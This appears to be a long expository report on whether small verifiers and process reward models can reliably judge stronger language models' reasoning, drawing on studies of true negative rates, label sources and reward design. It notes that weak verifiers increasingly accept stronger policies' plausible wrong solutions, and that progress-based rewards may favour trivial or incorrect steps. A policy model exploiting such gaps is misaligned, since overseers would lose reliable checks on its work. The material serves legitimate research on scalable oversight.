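The comparison shows which system gets more answers right, not whether the small verifier is a good judge. The 175B policy is more accurate to begin with, so it could score higher even with a poor verifier. Each verifier was also normally trained on solutions from the policy it would later judge, so it could learn that policy's typical mistakes. If coarse cues are enough to spot those mistakes, a small model can learn the cues, but they may stop working once the policy improves and makes different mistakes.

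### Fifteen models judge one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues tested this with models that had no special training as verifiers. They used GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each of the fifteen models served as both a policy and a verifier, giving 225 pairings. The 4,444 problems came from twelve benchmarks. Just over half were in mathematics, ranging from GSM8K to the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. The rest were multiple-choice questions on college subjects and problems that require reasoning about short texts or graduate-level science.

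The researchers kept eight of each policy's 64 attempts at a problem, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifier read the problem and one solution, without a reference answer, then wrote out its reasoning and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even by a lucky guess, so these are whole-solution verdicts in the looser sense.

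Strong policies tend to fail on harder problems than weak ones do, which could make their mistakes harder to catch however the solutions are written. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues measured TNR only on problems that every policy got wrong at least once. For each problem, they randomly selected one wrong solution per policy, and they averaged the results over eight such selections.

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a TNR of 0.68 for solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 0.17 for solutions by Qwen3-32B, so it accepted 83% of the stronger policy's wrong solutions. TPR was above 0.7 in most pairings and rose towards 1 as the policies got stronger. Even with a perfect TPR, Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy on Qwen3-32B's solutions would be only 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

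Qwen2.5-72B is larger than Qwen3-32B but seems to be weaker by solve rate. On one band of hard mathematics problems, about 40% of Qwen2.5-72B's attempts were correct, compared with about 60% of Qwen3-32B's. The low TNR is therefore an example of a weaker model failing to catch a stronger model's mistakes.

The true negative rate (TNR) fell in the same way for nearly all the verifiers and in all three subject areas. It also fell for Qwen3-235B, for two Qwen3 models in their long-reasoning mode, and for Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one with instructions to solve the problem first and the other with instructions to check the solution step by step.

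Mislabelled solutions could explain a small part of the drop. Suppose the automatic grading marks 1% of correct solutions as wrong. If a policy is right 40% of the time, fewer than 1% of the solutions marked wrong are actually correct. If it is right 95% of the time, 16% are, and a verifier's measured TNR falls when it rightly accepts them. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by rechecking apparent failures with several other answer-matching programs and two language models. That check would not catch errors in the benchmarks' reference answers, but such errors would have to be very common to account for a fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

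A TNR measured on one policy's solutions therefore poorly predicts how the verifier will do on another's. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers in reinforcement learning, cites the same two figures and notes that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of solutions, while a policy in training keeps changing.

### Mistakes that look like correct work

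Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak policies make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong policies make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. They illustrate this with a problem that asks for the probability of an even sum when Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random. Of the 36 possible pairs, 25 have two odd primes and one has two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

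Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added the probabilities of all the cases, including that one, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as verifier, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18.

GPT-4o's solution missed the case where both players pick 2. It stated that both numbers must be odd, counted 25 pairs out of 36, and answered 25/36. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that first claim. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the claim, confirmed that 6 × 6 is 36 and 5 × 5 is 25, and accepted the solution. Qwen had solved the same problem when judging Llama's attempt, so it was evidently capable of finding GPT-4o's mistake.

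A larger test of the explanation used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong solutions for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the smaller the share of its wrong solutions that contained any of these errors.

Surface errors become rarer and TNR falls as policies improve. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because many other things also change, including the length and polish of the solutions. A more direct test would take wrong solutions from a single policy and check whether verifiers reject those with surface errors more often than those without. GPT-4.1-mini, which looked for the errors, is also a kind of verifier. If arithmetic mistakes are harder to spot in strong policies' solutions, it will miss more of them, and surface errors will seem rarer than they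 are.

A verifier can reject a solution with no final answer without following the reasoning. Some of the high TNR on weak policies may come from these easy rejections. If so, the verifiers were worse at finding faulty reasoning than a TNR of 0.68 suggests, and they lose less of that skill when the policy improves than the drop in TNR implies.

### How much a lower TNR costs

The practical cost of a lower TNR depends on how often the policy is right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give a formula for verifier gain, the improvement in accuracy from keeping only the accepted solutions. If a is the policy's accuracy, then

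verifier gain = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)) − a

The numerator is the share of all solutions that are correct and accepted. The denominator adds those that are wrong and accepted. Here is the gain for a verifier with a TPR of 0.95, using the two TNRs that Zhou and colleagues measured and two made-up policy accuracies:

| Policy accuracy | TNR | Correct among accepted | Verifier gain |
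|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes for the verifier to remove, which alone would lower the gain from 0.22 to 0.09 in this example. Its mistakes are also harder to catch, which lowers the gain further, to 0.02.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct solutions to wrong ones. Filtering multiplies the odds by TPR / (1 − TNR). With a TNR of 0.68 the multiplier is about 3, so a policy that gets three solutions right for every two wrong ends up with about nine for every two. With a TNR of 0.17 the multiplier is 1.14, so filtering hardly changes the odds. The multiplier is above 1 whenever TPR and TNR add up to more than 1, that is, whenever balanced accuracy is above 0.5. A verifier slightly better than guessing therefore still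 raises accuracy slightly by this measure, however strong the policy is.

The formula can overstate the benefit because it pools solutions to different problems. Suppose a policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects 90% of wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted solutions are correct, so the formula gives a gain of 41 points. But if we sample solutions to each problem until the verifier accepts one, we eventually accept a wrong answer to every problem the policy can't solve, so accuracy stays at 50%.

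Zhou and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share of correct solutions for each problem separately and then averaging. Lu and colleagues use the pooled version, but they compared it with actual resampling for 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. The pooled formula therefore seems reliable for ranking pairs of models, but less so for predicting how many points a verifier will add.

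### Where GPT-4o does little better than a 7B model

Replacing a weak verifier with a stronger one can help less as the policy gets stronger. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B filter solutions from a weak, a medium and a strong policy. As the policy got stronger, both verifiers' true negative rates (the share of wrong solutions they rejected) fell and the gap between them narrowed, which shrank GPT-4o's advantage. Its advantage was also smaller on the easiest and the hardest problems.

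When the policy is strong, the small verifier (Qwen2.5-7B) can replace the large one (GPT-4o) in mathematics and in reasoning about texts, but only because neither helps much. In mathematics, the gain with the strong policy peaked at about 0.1 for both verifiers. In reasoning about texts, both rejected fewer than half of the strongest policy's wrong solutions (a TNR below 0.5), and Qwen2.5-7B rejected slightly more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was marginally better overall only because it accepted more of the correct solutions.

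Zhou and colleagues conclude that a stronger verifier alone can't solve the problem. That is true of the switch from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and doesn't reason at length before answering. Newer models can catch at least some of a frontier policy's mistakes, even their own. Pandit and colleagues had the three policies in Hard2Verify check their own solutions step by step. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Accepting every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. The comparison with GPT-4o shows that a moderately better verifier may add little, but it doesn't show what a far better one can do.

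Verification helped most with weak to medium policies. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B, but only 2.5 points more accurate after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% after filtering by GPT-4o, about the same as the 95.2% that GPT-4o achieved by solving the problems itself. GPT-4o used about 190 tokens to judge a solution and about 480 to write one. A strong model can therefore save money by checking a weaker model's solutions instead of writing its own, but this report concerns the reverse case, where the verifier is the weaker model.

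### Verifiers that resemble the policy

The drop in TNR may also depend on how similar the verifier and the policy are. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to factual questions. They counted the base models in a family, which had not been trained to follow instructions, as a separate family. The verifiers judged solutions as a whole, including their own, those by other models in their family, and those by models in other families.

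Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checking the work of models from other families. This difference was larger among models with better solve rates. Compared with weaker solvers, these models were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. A better solver was therefore a more accurate verifier on average, but no better at improving its own answers.

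Lu and colleagues offer one reason for the small gains from self-checking. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models often check their work while they solve a problem, so a further check by the same model finds little more. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The study also measured similarity directly, using a separate model to convert each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculating how close two models' solutions to the same problems were. The verifier accepted more incorrect solutions when it was more similar to the policy. Verifier gain fell clearly as similarity rose across 108 pairs from different families, but there was no clear trend across 24 pairs within families because the gains were small to begin with.

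Differences in policy strength could explain some of the apparent benefit of using a verifier from a different family. The Qwen3 models are among the best solvers in the study, so when one of them judges another family, it is often judging a weaker policy, whose mistakes are more common and easier to catch. A second analysis partly addresses this by measuring similarity as the probability each verifier assigned to a policy's text, relative to the average for that policy across all verifiers, so that it mainly compared different verifiers of the same policy. Gain still fell as similarity rose when the verifier and policy came from different families, but it rose very slightly when they came from the same family.

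If similarity between verifier and policy matters, it may explain some of the drop that Zhou and colleagues observed. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, comes from the same developer as Qwen3-32B but not Llama-3.1-8B, so it may have accepted more of Qwen3-32B's mistakes partly because it would make similar ones. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma and Llama verifiers also rejected fewer of the stronger policies' mistakes. But a developer choosing a small verifier should consider its family as well as its size, because the natural choice, a smaller model from the policy's own family, may be a poor one.

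### Small verifiers in selection and search

A verifier can also choose between candidate solutions or steps without rejecting any outright. Yilun Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the JETTS benchmark to test this in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. (Yefan Zhou led the study with fifteen models.) JETTS pairs ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters with eight policies of 6.7 to 72 billion. The judges are language models trained to compare or rate many kinds of answers. In one task, the judge picks the best of ten whole solutions. In another, it guides a beam search by comparing partial solutions after each new line and keeping the best five of ten.

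The baseline is the policy's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. A judge's helpfulness is

h = (accuracy with the judge − greedy accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − greedy accuracy)

where the best possible accuracy comes from picking a correct solution whenever there is one. If greedy accuracy is 80%, the best possible is 90% and the judge's choices are right 82% of the time, h is 0.2.

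In mathematics, helpfulness rose with the ratio of the judge's size to the policy's. When an 8B judge chose between solutions by a 70B policy, helpfulness was negative on average, meaning the user would have done better to take the greedy answer. The same held in beam search. Nine of the ten candidates come from random sampling, which tends to produce worse solutions than greedy decoding, so a small judge could choose better than chance and still score below zero. Picking at random scored −0.19 across all the whole-solution tasks.

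In JETTS, larger judges did better, but none reliably beat majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge. The two best 70B judges beat it on GSM8K, but only for relatively weak policies. RewardBench, a popular benchmark for judges, does not reveal how far the small ones lag behind. Skywork-Critic-8B trails the 70B version by only about 4% there, but on the whole-solution tasks in JETTS its helpfulness is 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the larger model.

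In beam search on mathematics problems, the small verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was by far the most helpful, ahead of every 70B judge. Unlike the judges, it was built to score steps of mathematical reasoning, so the small judges' poor results reflect their training as well as their size.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters with Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 to 72 billion. The PRM either chose between finished solutions or guided a search step by step, and the researchers looked for the best strategy for each policy. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was as follows:

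| Policy | One attempt | Majority vote | With a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4 | 68.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The PRMs' advantage over majority voting shrinks from 29 points for the smallest policy to less than 5 for the largest. Some of this drop is inevitable, because a policy that already gets 87% right has little room to improve. But the PRMs also remove a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, about 55% for the smallest policy and 36% for the largest.

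The PRM in the last column isn't always small, so these figures don't show the effect of small verifiers alone. The 7B policy reached 91.0 with a 72B PRM and 88.0 with a 7B one. Liu and colleagues conclude that a 7B PRM can also achieve strong results with a 72B policy, and they present this as a step towards weak models supervising strong ones. Their tables give no separate score for that pair, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

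The best way to use a PRM also changed with the policy. Small policies did best when the PRM selected each step, while the largest did best when it only chose between finished solutions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stronger policies not needing help with individual steps. Another possibility is that wrongly rejecting a step does more damage during a search than when choosing between finished solutions, and a strong policy produces more good steps to reject.

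Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5B verifier to score whole solutions and used the same verifier on AIME problems with policies of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Picking the highest-scoring solution worked worse than majority voting, and much worse when there were many candidates. Cobbe and colleagues had noticed something similar with their 6B verifier, whose accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then fell. With more candidates, it is more likely that a wrong solution will get a very high score.

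The small verifier did help when Montgomery and colleagues combined its scores with voting. The simplest version adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. This weighted vote beat majority voting for all four policies. With 32 solutions per problem from the 32B policy, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 66.6% by majority vote, 60.8% by picking the top-scoring solution, and 68.8% by weighted vote. Scoring the solutions added only 2% to the compute needed to generate them.

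Weighted voting limits the harm a weak verifier can do. If the verifier can't tell a strong policy's solutions apart and gives them all the same score, the result is an ordinary majority vote. It does harm only if it scores wrong answers higher than right ones often enough to overturn a correct majority. The drawback is that the verifier can rarely get a correct answer selected when only one or two of the 32 solutions reached it.

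## How does the way a small verifier is trained limit what it can judge?

After training on human step labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed the prompted 72B model from the same family on ProcessBench, so training can make up for a lot of size. But a person or an automated method must first label the training steps, and the verifier tends to learn that labeler's mistakes. The labels are least reliable for hard steps, which are the ones a stronger policy is most likely to write.

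### Where step labels come from

Human graders produce the most trusted labels, at a high price. PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, has 800,000 step labels but covers only about 12,000 problems. A cheaper option is to have a strong language model read each solution and mark its steps. Monte Carlo labelling needs no judge at all, only problems with known final answers, since the label depends on how often a model can finish the solution from a given step:

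estimated correctness of a step = completions that reach the right answer / completions attempted

*SCAN* calls the model that finishes the solutions the "completer." Researchers commonly generate eight completions per step, and many turn the fraction that succeed into a yes-or-no label by calling a step correct if at least one completion succeeds.

Suppose a policy opens an Olympiad solution with a sound but unusual substitution, and the completer can finish correctly from there only 5% of the time. The probability that all eight attempts fail is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 0.66, so this sound step gets the label "wrong" about two times out of three. A completer that succeeds half the time would mislabel it in only 0.4% of cases.

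The opposite error happens when the completer repairs a mistake. In the cable problem, the policy priced two services at $8 because it missed the word "each". A completer that continues from that step may correct the price to $16 and reach the right answer, $34. If it does this in one attempt out of ten, the wrong step has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57, of getting the label "correct", because one success in eight attempts is enough.

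More attempts don't solve the problem. With 64 attempts, the sound substitution gets the wrong label only 4% of the time, but the mispriced bundle now almost always passes. Requiring more successes doesn't help either, because the completer succeeds more often from the wrong step (10%) than from the sound one (5%), so any cut-off that rejects the wrong step also rejects the sound one. The fraction measures how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, which often correlates with whether the last step was correct but isn't the same thing.

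*SCAN* measured both errors by comparing Monte Carlo labels from four completers, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, against the human labels in ProcessBench. Labels that put the first mistake too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. For labels that put it too late, the pattern depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they came mostly from problems it usually solved, presumably because it could recover from the mistake, but with Llama-3.1-8B they were not concentrated in such problems. The labels that agreed with the human ones came mostly from problems that were easy for the completer, which are not the problems where a strong policy most needs checking.

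A better completer may not fully solve the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that labels depend heavily on which model does the completing, and that models that reflect on and correct their work cause wrong steps to be labeled correct. Current reasoning models routinely correct themselves, so using one as the completer should reduce false rejections in the labels but probably increase false acceptances.

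### The Qwen team compares three kinds of label

How much do these errors matter once a verifier has learned from them? Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7B model on labels from each source. The authors belong to Alibaba's Qwen team. They made Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions, then had Qwen2.5-72B judge the steps of the same solutions. For human labels they used PRM800K. They also tried Math-Shepherd, an older public set of Monte Carlo labels. These are first-error results on ProcessBench:

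| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K (balanced F1) | OlympiadBench: TPR | OlympiadBench: TNR | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 264,000 | 68.2 | 87.3 | 35.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 97.1 | 24.7 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 41.3 | 12.7 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 93.8 | 7.4 | 28.9 |

The human labels in PRM800K did best on average with the fewest samples, although they cover only MATH problems. PRM800K also contains different solutions from the other datasets, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The 72B judge and the team's Monte Carlo labels covered the same solutions, so the 6-point gap between them comes from the labels alone.

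The verifier trained on the newer Monte Carlo labels was the best of the four on grade-school problems but did very poorly on Olympiad problems, where it rejected more than half of the correct solutions. We would expect this if the completer often failed to reach the right answer from sound but hard steps. The Math-Shepherd verifier, also trained on Monte Carlo labels, accepts nearly everything, so these labels don't always make a verifier too strict. Both verifiers find very few of the mistakes in Olympiad solutions.

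Zhang and colleagues also had each verifier choose among eight solutions by a 7B policy, and the order reversed. The verifier trained on their own Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, the one trained on the 72B judge's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. Majority voting beat all three, at 66.2%. The ranking makes sense because best-of-N counts only final answers, and Monte Carlo labels estimate how likely a right final answer is. A developer who tests verifiers only by best-of-N could therefore pick the one that is worst at finding wrong steps.

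The effect of the training labels is clearest on solutions that have a right answer but contain a wrong step. Across the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels found the mistake in about a third, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd labels found it in under 4%.

To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the 72B judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived, and a verifier trained on those did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team then filtered a larger set of 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, still reports that automatic labels can fall short of human or model-judged ones and that filtering helps,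 though its evidence is from 2025.

Part of this small verifier's skill therefore comes from a judge ten times its size. That isn't a problem when the policy is also small, but the strongest policies have no judge that much larger than they are.

### The same 7B verifier with a 72B policy

Zhang and colleagues tested their finished verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on two policies. It beat majority voting by 1.4 points on average over seven sets of problems when choosing among eight solutions per problem from a 7B policy. With a 72B policy, it scored 0.3 points below majority voting, and they concluded that using a 7B PRM to supervise a 72B policy is difficult. Liu and colleagues were more optimistic about this pairing of sizes.

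With the 72B policy, however, the small verifier's lower average came mostly from one test set. It beat majority voting on five of the seven sets, including MATH and OlympiadBench, and lost by about a point on Minerva Math. On MMLU STEM, a set of science and technology questions, it lost by 8.5 points. Without that set, it would have finished a point ahead on average. The 72B verifier, trained in the same way, also lost to majority voting on MMLU STEM, by 2.6 points. Both verifiers were trained on mathematics, so these losses may be due more to a lack of practice with science questions than to the verifiers' size. With the weaker policy, the small verifier scored slightly above majority voting even on MMLU STEM, so its narrow training did visible harm only when the policy was strong.

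### Most labelled steps are correct

Human labels have a drawback too, because they can bias a verifier towards accepting steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are labelled correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. One wrong step is enough to spoil a solution, and several correct steps usually come before it. Standard training scores each step separately, so an unsure verifier does best by leaning towards "correct".

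On PRMBench, a step-level benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones. PRM800K can't be the direct cause of this high acceptance rate for wrong steps, because the verifier was trained on other labels. But the Qwen team removed every step after the first one labelled wrong from the training data, so a solution that first failed at step 5 supplied four correct steps and one wrong one. Any training set built this way is likely to have a similar imbalance.

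Agrawal and colleagues instead trained a verifier on pairs of continuations of the same partial solution, one correct and one wrong. The verifier only has to score the correct one higher, so a general tendency to accept steps doesn't help it. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps accepted fell from 69% to 47%.

PRM800K yielded only about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers raised the number to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. Such a step may be true but come too early. A verifier trained this way could learn to reject arguments that skip steps, which might be a problem with a strong policy that leaves out routine work.

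### Rewarding progress instead of correctness

If no stronger judge is available, perhaps a weaker model can supply useful labels. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it can, provided that the labels measure something other than correctness. They use a separate model, the prover, and reward a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer:

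A_μ(step h) = Q_μ(after step h) − Q_μ(after step h − 1)

Here μ is the prover, and Q_μ is its probability of finishing correctly from a given point, estimated from Monte Carlo completions. A step's score, A_μ, is the change in Q_μ from before the step to after it. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 45% after it, the step scores 0.15. A step that lowers the success rate from 30% to 10% scores −0.20. Search or training then uses Q_π + α × A_μ, where Q_π is the policy's own probability of success and α is a weight.

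A prover that is too strong is useless for this. If the policy merely restates the question, a very capable prover succeeds just as often afterwards as before, and it also succeeds after most mistakes, so nearly every step earns about zero. A very weak prover fails from everywhere, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the policy improves in one update, for an idealized case in which all the probabilities are known exactly. The bound gives two conditions for a useful prover:

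- Its rewards must differ enough between the steps that the policy might take from the same point. Formally, A_μ should have a high variance over those steps.
- Its ranking of the steps must not conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success. Formally, the average product of A_μ and A_π should not be too negative.

Neither condition requires the prover to be better at solving problems than the policy. A weaker prover qualifies if it succeeds after the policy's good steps and fails after the bad ones, even when the policy itself would succeed after either.

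Any model can be made into a stronger prover by letting it try K times and keeping a correct attempt if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. If the model succeeds 30% of the time from a good step and 15% of the time from a bad one, the difference is 0.15. Four attempts raise the probabilities to 0.76 and 0.48, and the difference to 0.28. With 32 attempts, both probabilities are above 0.99 and the difference almost disappears.

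The experiments followed this pattern. With a 2B policy from Google's Gemma 2 family, beam search on MATH problems worked best when the prover had four attempts rather than two or 32. Setlur and colleagues then used plain 2B, 9B and 27B models as provers for one another. The 9B model was the best prover for the 2B policy, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B policy. For the 27B policy, the 9B prover worked better than the 27B one.

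That last result is the one that bears on weaker verifiers, because the 9B prover and the 9B verifier that learned to predict the rewards were both smaller than the 27B policy. But the 27B prover that the 9B prover beat was the policy itself, so the experiment compared a weaker prover with no separate prover at all, and there was no larger model to try. In reinforcement learning, a 2B prover was also the best choice for both the 2B and the 9B policy, and training with its rewards beat training on whole-solution scores by more than 7%. Both provers tried there became weaker than the policy within a few updates and still helped.

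These results all measure final-answer accuracy, so they aren't evidence about step-level accuracy. Setlur and colleagues say that a good reward may favour trivial or even incorrect steps if these help the policy find the answer, which is a serious limitation for someone who wants a correct proof.

### Correcting for a weak completer

*SCAN* tries to get correctness labels from a weak completer by adjusting for its weakness. It keeps flawed solutions only for problems that the completer solves reasonably often. It then divides the completer's success rate from each step by its overall solve rate on the problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time and also finishes correctly from a certain step 40% of the time, that step hasn't lowered its chance of success and gets the full score. *SCAN* applies this correction to the last two steps before the apparent first mistake,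 where a delayed label is most likely.

*SCAN* used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the completer to label 101,000 training samples, then trained a verifier about five times that size (7B) on them. The verifier scored 56.8 on first-error identification in ProcessBench, about the same as the 56.5 that the same 7B model scored when trained on human labels.

The two averages come from very different behaviour, though. On OlympiadBench, the verifier with *SCAN* labels found 45% of the mistakes, compared with 36% for the one with human labels, but it accepted only 45% of correct solutions, compared with 87%. Both sets of labels came from MATH problems, so a difference in topic doesn't explain the gap. The correction seems to have worked well for problems the completer could solve, while the verifier remained far too strict on harder ones.

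### Learning on easy problems, judging hard ones

Another approach is to collect good labels only where people can provide them and hope that the verifier's skill carries over to harder problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on MATH, whose problems have five difficulty levels. They trained both policies and verifiers on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five, using 7B and 34B versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model.

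Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting with their verifiers beat majority voting by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones. A 7B verifier also helped select among a 34B policy's solutions, though the gain was smaller than when a 34B verifier selected among a 7B policy's solutions. They conclude that verifiers generalize to harder problems better than policies do.

They also used a 7B verifier's scores to train a 7B policy, on problems of every level but with reference answers only for the easy ones:

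| Training of the policy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Example solutions only | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| Plus right answers on easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 |
| Plus verifier scores on all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 |

The gains on hard problems are tiny. Using the verifier gave 14.9%, against 14.1% for right answers alone. The published percentages suggest that the test set had 262 hard problems, which makes the difference two problems. Nearly all the improvement was on the difficulty levels for which the verifier had labels. In a second experiment with different training data, the verifier's advantage was again two hard problems.

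Programming gave a similar result for whole-solution verdicts. A 34B verifier trained only on introductory exercises chose among 16 programs written by a policy model of the same size. Compared with a single greedy attempt, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7% and the share of competition problems solved from 1% to 3%, again a gain of two problems.

These policies were weak even for their time. The 34B model solved about a quarter of the MATH test problems in one attempt, so its mistakes were probably easy to spot. The Qwen team's somewhat later verifier, trained on human labels, provides another test because it learned only from MATH problems and ProcessBench includes harder ones. Its ability to accept sound steps carried over to Olympiad problems much better than its ability to find mistakes. Between MATH and Omni-MATH, its TPR on first-error identification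 fell from 90% to 86%, while its TNR fell from 48% to 30%.

Frontier policies are even harder to judge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for finding the first error was less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench, which suggests that skill learned on ordinary competition problems doesn't reliably carry over to frontier policies. However, that verifier was trained on automatic labels, so training on careful human labels for easy problems might still work better.

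### Labels by majority vote

*ScalePRM* uses no reference answers or human graders. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times. Each step received the majority verdict from those checks. The researchers then picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step and used it as a training example for a 14B verifier.

This verifier scored 67.5 on first-error identification in ProcessBench. It scored 63.9 with a single check per solution instead of 16, and 66.4 with a single check by a model that could see the reference answer. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of the steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

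According to *ScalePRM*, seeing the right answer doesn't help more because it draws the checker's attention away from the steps. The checker then excuses flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and faults sound ones when it is wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers compared their own labels only with the majority verdict and the single check. The lead over reference answers is also only 1.1 points.

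The verifier in *ScalePRM* has more parameters than its policy. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a 14B verifier trained a 7B policy, and a 32B model had labelled the verifier's training data. The policy averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it was rewarded only for correct final answers. This shows that a policy can be trained without reference answers, but it doesn't show that this works without a larger model.

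In another run, closer to the weak case, the researchers replaced the 32B labeller with Qwen2.5-14B, the same model that wrote the solutions and was trained as the verifier. Majority voting raised the score from 61.8 to 65.1, almost as much as with the 32B labeller. A model can therefore improve as a verifier by learning from its own repeated checks, without a stronger judge or any known answers.

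Voting can remove only the mistakes that vary from one check to the next. If a labeller misjudges a step in four checks out of ten, the majority of 16 will usually be right. But if it doesn't know the theorem involved and misjudges the step in nine checks out of ten, the majority will almost always be wrong, and the verifier will learn the mistake. The rise from 76% to 89% agreement suggests that many of the 32B model's errors varied between checks. Those steps came from a 14B policy, though, and a much stronger policy would probably write more steps that the labeller misjudges every time.

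## Can longer reasoning or repeated checks make up for a smaller verifier?

A small verifier can use more compute by reasoning longer before each verdict or by checking the same solution several times. On ordinary competition problems, both methods have helped small verifiers outperform much larger ones. On frontier proofs, longer reasoning still helps, but a majority vote over short checks adds almost nothing. Repeated checks help more when each one looks for something different, or when one confirmed mistake is enough to reject a solution.

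### Small verifiers that reason before judging

Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM from four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without further training, these models checked solutions unreliably. On Olympiad-level solutions from ProcessBench, the 1.5B model gave no usable verdict more than half the time, often because it looped, ran out of tokens or answered in the wrong format. To train the models, the researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview write checks of PRM800K solutions and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These checks cover about 8,000 step labels, and training the 14B model on them took an hour and a half on one GPU.

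On the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, the F1 score for whole-solution verdicts rose from 5.0 to 76.3 for the 1.5B model and from 72.8 to 87.3 for the 14B model, compared with 39.1 for guessing. ThinkPRM-14B also beat an ordinary PRM built from the same 14B model by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, even though the researchers trained that PRM on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K, about 90 times as many as they used for ThinkPRM-14B.

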